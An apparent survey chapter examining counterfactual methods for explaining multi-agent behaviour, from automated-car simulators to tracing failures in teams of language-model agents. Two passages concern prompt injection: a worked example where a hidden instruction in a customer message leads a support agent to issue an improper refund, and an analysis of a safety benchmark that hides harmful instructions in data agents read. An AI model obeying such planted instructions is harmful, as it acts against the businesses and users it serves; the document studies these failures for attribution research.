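A passenger whose automated car suddenly changes lanes wants a reason, not a Shapley value. With a simulator of the car and the surrounding traffic, one can construct an answer in four steps: choose a change to the recorded events, run the simulation with that change, compare the outcomes, and describe the difference in words.

Suppose another vehicle cut in front of the car and braked, and the car then moved left. An engineer deletes the other vehicle and reruns the episode. If the car now stays in its lane, "it moved left because of the vehicle in front" is a good explanation. If the manufacturer had programmed the car to move left at that point on every trip, the same explanation would still sound right to the passenger, but the rerun would show the car moving left even without the other vehicle. An explanation can be convincing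 without being true of the rules the agents follow, so it matters whether a study measures how convincing its explanations are or how accurate they are.

### A language model that queries a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the changes and writes the explanation. In one of their driving scenarios, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and a user asks why. AXIS then works as follows:

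1. It converts the recording into text that lists the vehicles' movements and names their manoeuvres, such as "change lanes" or "give way".
2. The language model writes a query. It can ask what would have happened if a vehicle had performed a certain manoeuvre from a certain time, or if a vehicle had not been there. It can also add a vehicle or ask what one was doing at a given moment.
3. The simulator returns to the relevant time, makes the change and runs to the end of the episode. Apart from any forced manoeuvre, every vehicle keeps following its own policy.
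4. AXIS turns the new movements and vehicle 0's rewards into text, and the language model drafts an explanation.
5. The model sends further queries until it decides that it has enough information, or for at most ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation based on everything it has seen.

Because the vehicles keep their policies, these are post-policy questions. AXIS is meant for trained policies, but the vehicles in the experiments follow planning algorithms that search ahead for a good route. One of these algorithms, Monte Carlo tree search, relies on random sampling, so a rerun may differ from the recording even if nothing has been changed. The published procedure runs each query once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a change from this chance variation. (Replaying teams of language-model agents, the subject of the next section, raises the same problem.)

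### Scores from a judge model

Gyevnár and colleagues asked 22 questions about 10 scenarios with up to five vehicles. In two scenarios a vehicle behaves irrationally, and in three a vehicle is hidden from view. Five language models wrote explanations with and without AXIS, and another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, judged them. Claude scored each explanation's "perceived correctness" from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers wrote. It also used the explanations to predict a vehicle's goal and next action, each from four options.

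The table shows each model's results without AXIS and then with it.

| Model | Perceived correctness | Goals predicted, out of 22 | Next actions predicted, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

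(The paper gives the predictions as proportions, and its text lists o1 where its results have o4-mini.)

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improves perceived correctness by at least 7.7 per cent for every model, although the scores for DeepSeek-R1 imply a gain of 7.2 per cent. They also report that AXIS improves goal prediction by at least 23 per cent for four models. These goal prediction gains are relative, and for GPT-4.1 the gain is three more correct answers out of 22.

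Without any explanation, Claude predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions. It predicted 52 per cent of goals with explanations from the models alone, and 65 per cent with AXIS. For actions, AXIS raised the average from 53 to 57 per cent, but only because Llama improved greatly. The other four models together did slightly worse with AXIS than without it.

The way the researchers selected explanations also favours AXIS. AXIS drafts an explanation in every round, and they reported results for the draft with the best combination of preference and correctness scores from Claude. The models without AXIS had one attempt. If five drafts are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will be about 0.6 points above average, which is as large as most of the gains in the table. The effect on correctness is probably smaller,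 because the selection also depended on preference. A real user couldn't select drafts this way, because scoring correctness requires an expert's explanation for comparison.

Perceived correctness is a language model's rating of how closely an explanation agrees with the researchers' own. The researchers know the scenarios well, so their explanations are probably right, and agreeing with them is some evidence of truth. But if a car were programmed to move left, an expert who didn't know this would write a false explanation, and other explanations would score higher for repeating it. The prediction tasks are a better test of truth because the answers are facts about the vehicles. However, an explanation that mentions where a vehicle went in a simulation can reveal the answer even if the reason it gives is wrong.

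The preference score measures how convincing Claude finds the explanations, combining its ratings for completeness, satisfaction, trustworthiness and detail. AXIS clearly raised the score for DeepSeek-V3 but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and Llama. Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which the researchers suspect people would find unnecessary.

### What people thought

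An earlier system, CEMA, was tested on people. It is based on a psychological theory of how people choose causes (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*). According to the theory, people imagine several alternative worlds and pick the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome.

CEMA returns to a moment before the car's decision and simulates 100 versions of what follows. In each version, it draws the other vehicles' destinations and paths from a prediction based on their earlier movements, and the car plans its route. CEMA then fits a simple statistical model to find which features of the traffic best predict whether the car changes lanes. To find the car's purpose, it compares the average rewards in versions where the car changes lanes and versions where it does not. In the scenario above, it finds that the car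 changes lanes to reach its destination sooner, because the vehicle in front is slowing down.

Since the other vehicles' paths are drawn at random, the simulations resemble a randomised experiment, so a correlation in them is better evidence of a cause than one in recorded traffic. However, some of CEMA's features also depend on what the car does. The car can go faster than a slow vehicle ahead only by changing lanes, so "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" is partly a result of changing lanes, yet CEMA gives it as a reason for doing so.

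In the human study, 54 people watched animated scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people rated explanations from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 best human ones for each scenario. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 out of 5. The human explanations averaged 0.16 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers did not highlight CEMA's explanations, the difference was 0.22 and statistically significant.

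Half of the raters answered questions about their trust in automated vehicles before reading any explanations, and half answered afterwards. The second group reported slightly more trust, but they had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so this comparison can't show that CEMA's were responsible. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, but they may have been more trusting to begin with.

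These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are. The study did not test whether people would have rated plausible but false explanations just as highly. The evidence that CEMA's explanations are true comes from a separate comparison with expert explanations of four scenarios. CEMA identified the same main causes as the experts, and still did when Gyevnar and colleagues added vehicles, up to 20 in one scenario.

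### Scoring agents by replacing them

Other methods give each agent a score. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaces all of an agent's actions with random ones and measures how much worse the group does. If the group's outcome is *Y* and its average outcome with agent *i*'s actions replaced is *Yᵢ*, the agent's score is *Y* − *Yᵢ*. Weinberg describes this as asking what would have happened if the agent had not learned anything. The score does not measure the effect of changing a single decision.

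In a small gridworld, replacing the first agent lowered the outcome by 4.20, replacing the second by 5.80, and replacing both by 10.20. Weinberg also reports Shapley values of 4.87 for the first agent and 5.33 for the second, and considers this more even split fairer. But the three figures above give Shapley values of 4.30 and 5.90. The first agent adds 10.20 − 5.80 = 4.40 if it joins first and 4.20 if it joins second, for an average of 4.30. Weinberg estimates the values by sampling groups of agents, which may explain the error, although two agents can form only four groups, including the empty one.

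Either way, the second agent, which was more skilled, has the higher score. This comparison tests whether the scores are correct, because Weinberg set the agents' skill levels rather than relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation. The test is weak, though, because a correct score need not match skill. A skilled agent may contribute little if its partner could do the same job.

According to Weinberg, the other agents "respond naturally" when one agent is replaced, but their responses are predictions from a statistical model fitted to past episodes. Although the model accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, partners in those episodes mostly act sensibly. Replacing a partner with random actions creates situations that are rare or absent in the data, so the predictions are least reliable where the method most depends on them. The agents in the experiments followed simple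 greedy rules, so running those rules directly would have shown how the agents respond.

The results are also hard to interpret. In a traffic-light task, all three agents have negative scores in the results table, meaning that random switching would have done better, but the discussion describes the scores as positive. MACIE also calculates a "synergy index", (*Y* − *S*) / max(*Y*, *S*), where *S* is the sum of the outcomes when only one agent at a time follows its policy and the rest act at random. In a navigation task, *Y* was −73.4 and the index was 0.461, which Weinberg takes to mean that the agents did 46 per cent better together. But when *Y* and *S* are both negative, the index is positive only if the group did worse. An index of 0.461 implies that *S* was about −50, which is higher than the group's −73.4.

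*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) also uses random actions, but to find the moments when an agent's choice matters most. It randomises an agent's actions at some steps, and a large drop in reward marks a critical moment. All the agents learn when to randomise while they are still learning the task, so each adapts to partners that sometimes act at random. The other agents' responses are real, but they come from policies that the method helped to shape. An engineer explaining a finished system would need to know whether agents trained without this randomisation respond the same way.

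AXIS avoids both problems because its simulator runs the policies that the vehicles actually follow. CEMA comes closer to holding the other vehicles' actions fixed. In each simulation, those vehicles follow paths predicted beforehand, so they don't choose new ones when the car changes lanes.

### Explanation as a property of the system

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses formal logic to check whether a system always gives people enough information to find an explanation, instead of producing one for them. A hyperproperty is a property of a set of possible runs rather than of a single run. Explainability is a hyperproperty because what a person knows depends on which other runs would have looked the same to them.

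In one example, a recruiter wants an applicant for a particular job (accounting, sales or IT) and of a particular gender. The applicant chooses both attributes without knowing what the recruiter wants, and gets an offer only if both match. The requirement is that whenever the applicant gets no offer, there is a specific alternative application that the applicant knows would have succeeded.

Suppose a woman applies for an IT job and the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If the applicant sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked, and the requirement is met. If the preferences stay hidden, she knows that one of the other five combinations would have succeeded, but not which one, so the requirement is not met.

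Explaining a rejection doesn't make the system fair or give the applicant any control over it. If the recruiter had wanted a man for IT, the explanation would be that the applicant would have got the offer if she had been a man. She also can't use the explanation to secure an offer next time, because the recruiter may choose new preferences in every round.

Finkbeiner and Siber interpret counterfactuals in terms of closeness, following David Lewis. To find out what would have happened under a different application, they look for the runs that contain this application and otherwise change as little as possible. In the hiring example, the recruiter's preferences therefore stay the same. (Strictly, their formula uses "might": at least one of the closest runs must lead to an offer. Here there is only one closest run.)

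With such a measure of closeness, the answer depends on what the model allows the other agents to do. In the pricing example from the introduction, if the model allows the rival to charge any price, the rival still charges 8 in the closest run where A charges 10. If the model requires the rival to match A's price, the rival charges 10. So other agents keep their actual actions unless their rules force them to change.

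Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can always check requirements of this kind if the system has a finite number of states. The check covers every possible run of the model, so its result is true of the model whether or not anyone finds the explanation convincing. But it guarantees nothing about a real system that differs from the model. The check also assumes that people remember everything they have observed and draw every conclusion that follows from it. A real applicant might see the recruiter's preferences and still misunderstand why she was rejected.

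### Looking for coordination failures

Developers also need to find failures before they can explain them. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes DisQ, a method for testing agents that learn to estimate how much reward they will receive. If the agents share a reward, their estimates should roughly agree, so a situation where one expects 100 and another expects 20 may indicate a failure. DisQ compares the estimates at the start of an episode and runs the test only if they differ by more than a set threshold.

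In one task, a "speaker" that can't move guides a "listener" that can't speak. Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5 per cent of those from random tests. When the two agents had trained separate networks, a search for bad starting positions found failures in 10.8 per cent of the episodes it ran. With DisQ, the search ran far fewer episodes, and 22.7 per cent of them were failures.

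DisQ did not always help. It made no difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because the agents' starting positions have almost no effect on the reward. In a task where three agents with a shared network spread out to cover landmarks, random tests selected by DisQ failed less often than ordinary ones (3.4 per cent compared with 5 per cent). It also did worse than random testing on some partly trained agents, whose reward estimates were still unreliable.

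Agents often observe different parts of a situation and may reasonably expect different rewards, so a difference between their estimates does not necessarily mean that they are failing to coordinate. When the agents share a network, their estimates can differ only because their observations differ.

Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, rather than by an agent that would act badly with any partner. They acknowledge that their experiments measure only low rewards, which can't distinguish the two causes. Simulated alternatives could help a tester tell them apart. The tester could restart a failed episode from the same position and replace one agent with a partner whose choices fit the other's. If the team then succeeds, incompatible choices probably caused the original failure. If it fails with every partner the tester tries, the remaining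 agent may be acting badly, or the starting position may be too difficult.

### Testing an explanation's claims

The simulator used to produce an explanation can also test it. When AXIS used DeepSeek-R1 to explain vehicle 0's lane change, the model wrote that the vehicle moved left "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. Its evidence was that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1's manoeuvre was prevented, and that removing vehicle 1 also made the lane change unnecessary.

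An engineer could check the simulator's records to see whether the model reported these results accurately. Even if it did, the results show that vehicle 1's manoeuvre was necessary for the lane change, not that it was the only cause. Vehicle 0's destination probably mattered too, since reaching it meant continuing past the junction. To test this, the engineer could give vehicle 0 a new destination that requires turning right and rerun the episode with vehicle 1 still slowing down. If vehicle 0 then stays behind vehicle 1, its original destination was also a cause, and "exclusively" is false.

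The published evaluations of AXIS and CEMA do not report how often the claims in their explanations pass this kind of test. Measuring this would not require a judge's opinion or an expert's explanation.

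## Can a failed run by language-model agents be traced to its cause?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message to another agent. Developers often combine several into a team, where one agent plans and others search, calculate or check. When a team gives a wrong answer, the developer usually has a log of every message and tool call, but still has to work out which agent caused the failure and at which step.

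Suppose a user asks a team of agents for the cost of three laptops. The researcher agent opens a shop's page, which lists the laptop at £400, but reports £500. The analyst agent multiplies by three to get £1,500, and the writer agent gives that figure to the user. Most people would blame the researcher, although the answer would also have been right if the analyst had somehow written £1,200, so even in this simple case more than one change would have fixed the error.

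### Reading the log

The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, consists of logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Each log has a label giving the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. A model predicts the decisive step from the log. Step accuracy is the share of logs for which the predicted step matches the labelled one. Agent accuracy is the share for which the predicted step belongs to the labelled agent, even if it is the wrong step.

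*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on both parts of the benchmark. Logs average 9 steps in the algorithm-generated part and 29 in the hand-crafted part. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
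| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 | 13 | 46 | 0 |

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the benchmark's original step accuracies as 25.5 per cent on one part and 8.8 per cent on the other. The newer models do much better, but they still name the wrong step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones. The differences between the newer models mean little, because the percentages fit test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the best model on the long logs got 11 right and the second best got 10.

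Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the failing step from the internal activations of small open models. With Qwen 2.5 7B on short logs, the probe found the labelled step 48 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the best of three ways of prompting the model. They conclude that the model contains information about the failure that doesn't appear in its output. But only the probe was trained on labelled logs, so part of its advantage may come from learning where labels tend to fall.

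A rule that ignores a log's content can score very well at locating the mistake in a failed run. Naagarajan and Streif studied an agent that serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. On their data, a rule that always picks the last step as the mistake is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Most of the failures are omissions, in which the agent stops before the job is done, and the convention for labelling an omission puts the mistake near the end of the run. They propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. The methods they tested do no better than such a rule on failures where the agent gives up, though several published systems keep a clear advantage on other data.

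### Making failures with a known cause

Researchers can get reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each built by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. The researchers know which step they put the error in, so nobody has to infer the label from the log.

The injected step is certainly an error, but it caused the failure only if the run would otherwise have succeeded. One earlier success does not guarantee that. If a team succeeds four times in five from a given point, one in five of the runs with an injected error would have failed anyway. Injected errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those agents make themselves.

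*AgenTracer* combines injected faults with counterfactual replay, in which a program replaces steps of a failed run and tests whether the outcome changes. It uses the resulting data to train a small, 8-billion-parameter model to find failures. This model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 per cent. *Who&When Pro* objects that if this kind of pipeline regenerates the whole run, the part before the change may drift from the original, so the comparison involves more than one change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody has reported how often this happens.

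Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, try to get more out of the log itself. They convert its list of messages into a graph of causes and effects and search the graph for the failure. In the laptop example, the graph can point to the researcher's price, since the analyst's total depends on it. But an arrow drawn from a log is a hypothesis about what an agent relied on, because an analyst that received the researcher's message may have ignored it and looked up the price itself.

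A run can fail through no fault of any agent, because a test is broken or the task is impossible as written. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an AI judge that separates agents' failures from defects in a software-engineering benchmark. The judge can run code and tests as well as read the log. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators agreed with one another at 0.93, and the best judge, based on GPT-5.2 Codex, reached 0.83. Weaker judges too often attributed agents' errors to the task.

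### Changing a step and running on

A developer who can restart the team from the middle of a run can test possible causes instead of relying on reading the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model whose random part is the language model's choice of action. Its software can force an action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent has read, or swap the model from a given step onward. Its basic operation is to resample a step, which means keeping everything before the step fixed, letting the same model choose again, and continuing the run to the end. After many reruns, it compares the rate of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

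In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent makes this bad decision in 30 per cent of runs and the later steps follow automatically.

| Step resampled | Chance of an improper refund | Reduction from the actual run |
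|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decide on the refund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

Resampling the order lookup also resamples the decision that follows it, so the lookup appears to matter as much as the decision. We therefore can't locate the cause by the size of the effect. Shah corrects for this with the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. In this example, that is the decision, the last step at which choosing again could have prevented the refund.

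The rule is less convincing in a team with a checker. Suppose a second agent reviews the first agent's decisions and catches 60 per cent of the bad ones, but missed this one. Resampling the review lowers the chance of an improper refund from 1 to 0.4, so the rule picks the review. The review was the last chance to stop the refund, but many people would still say the first agent made the mistake. A developer who follows the rule will tend to spend time on checkers rather than on the agents whose errors they catch.

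The step identified as the cause can also depend on how many reruns the developer pays for. If resampling a later step would rescue the run only 5 per cent of the time, 20 reruns will usually be too few to distinguish that effect from zero, but 200 will usually be enough. The extra reruns would then move the supposed cause to that later step.

For failures that need two mistakes, Shah uses the Shapley value, which is also used to divide blame between vehicles and factories. In his test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, which lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09. Resampling only the second step lowers it to 0.3. These reductions, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to 1.61, although resampling both steps lowers the risk by only 0.91. The Shapley value splits that 0.91 equally, giving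 each step 0.455. The software's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

Shah built the test cases, so the right answers are known, but the cases are artificial models with a few steps. The method has not had a comparable test on real failures of language-model agents.

### A repair that comes late

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses repairs instead of random redraws. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step of a failed run except the last. The software applies each correction, works out what would follow, and gives the step a score of 1 if any of the three turns the failure into a success.

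In the laptop example, changing the researcher's figure from £500 to £400 makes the run succeed, so the researcher's step scores 1. The analyst's step also scores 1, because the writer reports the right total if the software replaces "3 × 500 = 1,500" with "3 × 400 = 1,200". But the analyst made no mistake. It correctly multiplied the figure it received, and the replacement relied on the £400 figure, which the analyst never had.

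Choosing the earliest successful repair, as the Who&When definition does, gives the right answer here, but it can place the blame too early. Suppose the run began with a planning agent that told the researcher to find the price. Adding "the price is £400" to the plan would also make the run succeed, so the planner would be blamed for the researcher's misreading. A better test would allow only repairs that an agent could have made from what it had seen. The analyst could not have known that the price was £400, so its step would no longer count as a cause unless its job included checking prices.

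The risk is greater because CausalFlow normally shows the correct answer to the model that writes the repairs, with an instruction not to use it directly. The full method repaired only 21.9 per cent of failures on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions, and performance there fell by 21 percentage points when Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer. Without the answer, performance hardly changed on school arithmetic and rose on programming tasks. Many repairs on the web-search questions therefore seem to have depended on knowing the answer.

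Across four benchmarks, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. (For the programming benchmark, the reported 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the stated total of 947.) Many of these repairs were not rerun. Where no program can check the result, a language model predicts whether the changed run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of repairs by hand on the two web-browsing benchmarks and found about 91 and 86 per cent of them sound.

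If a step counts as a cause whenever any repair works, trying more repairs also makes the step more likely to be counted. Suppose the remaining steps are random and a rerun from the unedited step would succeed 30 per cent of the time. If three repairs are tried and none has any effect, at least one rerun will still succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. Rerunning from the unedited step equally often and comparing the success rates corrects for this.

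CausalFlow then has two model critics judge each proposed cause. It averages the step's score with the critics' confidence-weighted agreement and keeps steps that average at least 0.5. If both critics disagree that a step caused the failure, a step whose repair worked averages only 1/3 and CausalFlow drops it, so the critics can overrule a successful repair test.

CausalFlow works on runs by a single agent. DoVer, an earlier method that Bonagiri and colleagues compare with CausalFlow, is for teams in which one agent directs others. It uses the log to form hypotheses about what went wrong, then tests them by editing a plan or message at a saved point and letting the team continue. Testing a few hypotheses takes much less computation than repairing every step, but a successful edit still shows only that the edit would have helped, and the error may have been somewhere else.

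### Where the run was lost

Reruns can also test the labels. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart a coding agent from many points in a failed run and record how often it succeeds. If *V*ₜ is the chance of success after step *t*, the loss at that step is *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ. The losses over a failed run add up to the chance of success at the start, so each step's share of the failure is its loss divided by that starting chance. If the chance goes from 0.6 to 0.5, then 0.1 and then 0, the three steps have shares of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

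The agent first attempted each of 150 programming tasks eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. The study uses failed runs from 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because a run that was bound to fail has no step at which the chance of success was lost. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, each read 47 failed runs and looked for the first mistake in each one. They named a mistake 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

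For 107 of the 162 labels, the measured chance of success was no lower after the labelled step than before it. Only 7 labels marked the step with the largest drop. Another 43 came after the point of no return, when the agent had almost no chance of success left. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. These may be real mistakes that the agent later corrected, but they did not cause a failure.

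Each chance at a labelled step comes from at least 16 reruns, which is few for judging a single label. If the true chance fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the measured chance would show no fall about a third of the time. Shen and colleagues also used 32 or more reruns to confirm the chances before and after the largest drop in only 13 of the 47 runs. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss because so many labels show no loss. It also isn't limited to AI judges, since a human annotator's labels showed no loss in 5 of the 10 cases tested.

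The measurements were also useful for choosing where to restart a run. Expected success rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when a simulated controller abandoned runs and restarted them at the point chosen from the measurements. Restarting at the points the judges had labelled lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08. Shen and colleagues report that real restarts confirmed the advantage of the point chosen from the measurements.

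Naagarajan and Streif use replay to find the agent's earliest change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer achieve the customer's goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent) contain such a change. In the rest, the goal was still achievable when the agent stopped. Shen and colleagues instead measure whether the same agent would have succeeded. If an agent always gives up after an awkward question, Shen and colleagues' measure counts the run as lost at that question. Naagarajan and Streif's test does not, because the correct actions could still achieve the goal.

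Both studies concern single agents. In a team, the chance of success after a message also depends on the agents who read it. A vague message may ruin a run only if the agent reading it is careless, so replacing that agent can change the step at which the run was lost.

### Does a rerun repeat the run?

All these methods assume that the developer can return the agents to the situation they were in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 situations, restored each one and compared how it continued with the original run. The restored data matched the saved data exactly, and five restored copies always behaved alike. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 at a failure rate of 20 per cent.

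The copies differed from the original because the saved data did not include the program's place in the long sequence from which it draws random numbers. The copies all restarted from the same wrong place, so their agreement with one another did not show that they matched the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the program's place in the sequence, every difference disappeared.

The final result was the same in every case because the scripted agent retried each failed tool until it worked. A developer who compared only final results would have missed the problem. The experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such a mismatch would change a real team's behaviour.

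Language models add randomness of their own. Providers' servers can give different outputs for the same input even when the model always picks its most likely word, because small rounding differences depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model behind an outside provider. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls and both complete episodes repeated exactly. The samples are small, but the results agree with Shah's observation that a local model handling one request at a time can be replayed exactly.

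Repeating a run exactly still doesn't determine what would have happened if something in it had been different. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a random number selects one. One could change an earlier message and keep the same random numbers, but as with the automated vehicle's software, the result would partly depend on the order in which the program lists the possible words. Once the new text is longer or shorter than the old one, the same random number also selects words at unrelated points in the two texts. Shah leaves this problem for later work.

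Resampling estimates how often runs would fail if continued from a given point in a recorded run. That is usually what a developer needs to know, but it measures the effect of an intervention in the recorded situation. It doesn't show whether this particular run would have succeeded under that intervention with the same random draws.

### A standard for causal claims

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim with an experiment. The researcher restores a saved situation, changes only the part of the history that the explanation mentions, and lets the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

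- correcting the errors in the history;
- attributing the same words to a different source;
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length;
- inserting an error where there was none.

The researcher should also restore the situation without changing anything and report how closely the result matches the original run, using a criterion fixed in advance. A claim about one particular run requires exact agreement, whereas a claim about how often something happens requires only that restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as original ones. For the second kind of claim, the researcher has to repeat each version many times. A method that reads logs takes less work and is acceptable under the standard if its results have been checked against experiments like these.

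Their other measurement shows how logs can be misread. They took 24,000 recorded runs from a safety benchmark in which attackers hide harmful instructions in the data an agent reads. Of the 9,199 unsafe runs they could classify, 84.9 per cent involved instructions in responses from online services, and the rest involved local files, memory or tool descriptions. But 84.6 per cent of the classified tasks put the instructions in service responses, so the high share of unsafe runs is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to them. After they adjusted for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

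Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe earlier experiments showing that changing a model's recorded history can greatly affect its behaviour. In one, models corrected a false statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or a tool than when the same words appeared as their own thought. In another, a repeated social dilemma, one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent when researchers replaced most of the recorded rounds with invented cooperative ones. Other models changed less.

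Editing the history alone can create situations that could never occur. If the support agent has already issued the refund, a history edited to show that it refused will not match the account balance. The developer then has to return to a point before the refund, or change both the history and the account.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that neither of their own measurements meets the standard, and they have not run the larger experiment they propose. They report that none of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, comes with a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. Their wider count of the literature is weaker evidence, because two AI agents made it from summaries of 41 papers and disagreed about what several of the papers had done.

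### The cost of reruns and actions that cannot be undone

Rerunning a 29-step log 20 times from every step would take 580 reruns. These would total 8,700 agent steps, or 300 times the original run, even though later starting points leave fewer steps to run. If half of the 20 reruns from a step succeed, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of success still runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 reruns for each failed run, although they concentrated on the stretches where the chance of success fell most. Calculating Shapley values would take even more reruns, because it requires them for combinations of steps.

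A developer can save money by having a model read the log first and testing only the steps it flags, as DoVer does. But the results on labels suggest that the model may not flag the step that caused the failure, in which case the tests will miss it.

Some actions have lasting effects that no amount of money can undo. A developer can restore a database but can't unsend an email, and a supplier who has received an order may already have shipped the goods. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations that give repeatable results. Shen and colleagues run their agents without network access, but could still rebuild only 70 of 94 recorded runs exactly and dropped the others. These methods therefore work best on failures in closed, repeatable environments, and these failures may differ from the ones that matter most in use.

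Using a language model to imitate a customer introduces its own errors. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer but kept the agent's settings the same, the score of one method for detecting failures from the text of a run fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A rerun with a simulated customer shows what would have happened with that customer, but a real one might have noticed the mistake and complained.

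### Training a team on its failures

Developers can use the same measurements to improve agents. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in that situation. If the environment is deterministic, the fall in the chance of success at a step equals the negative of the advantage, so training can discourage the actions that lowered that chance the most. Unlike the counterfactual baselines described in the introduction, which hold teammates' current actions fixed, this measure includes how teammates respond later in the run.

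Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training on pairs of a failed step and its repair, but their experiments test only the repairs. Such training would do harm if the cause were located in the wrong step. In the laptop example, the analyst would learn from its pair to write £400 after a colleague has reported £500. It would get better at guessing expected answers and worse at using what its colleagues tell it.

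### New messages or new strategies?

The agents in these reruns keep the same models and standing instructions. After a change, they may send different messages because they respond to what they read, but they still follow their existing rules. The answers are therefore post-policy. Causal Agent Replay can replace the model behind an agent from a chosen step on, but the developer picks the new model. The other agents do not learn of the replacement in advance, and they do not choose new ways of working in response.

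Language-model agents can change their behaviour a great deal without changing their strategy in this sense. The model that began to cooperate after researchers gave it an invented history had not itself changed. Its strategy already specified how it would act after either history, and the researchers changed only which one it received.

Suppose the laptop team gains an auditor that checks every price. If a developer inserts the auditor halfway through a recorded run, the other agents can react to its messages, but the researcher agent might have taken more care, or left the checking to the auditor, if the agents had known about it from the start. The developer could test this by announcing the auditor in every agent's instructions and rerunning the whole task. This comes closer to a pre-policy question because each agent can plan with the auditor in mind, though how it uses that information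 still depends on its earlier training. The methods in this section are not designed to predict what the team would do if the developer also rewrote the agents' instructions or retrained the team with the auditor present.

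## What changes when strategies are learned by training?

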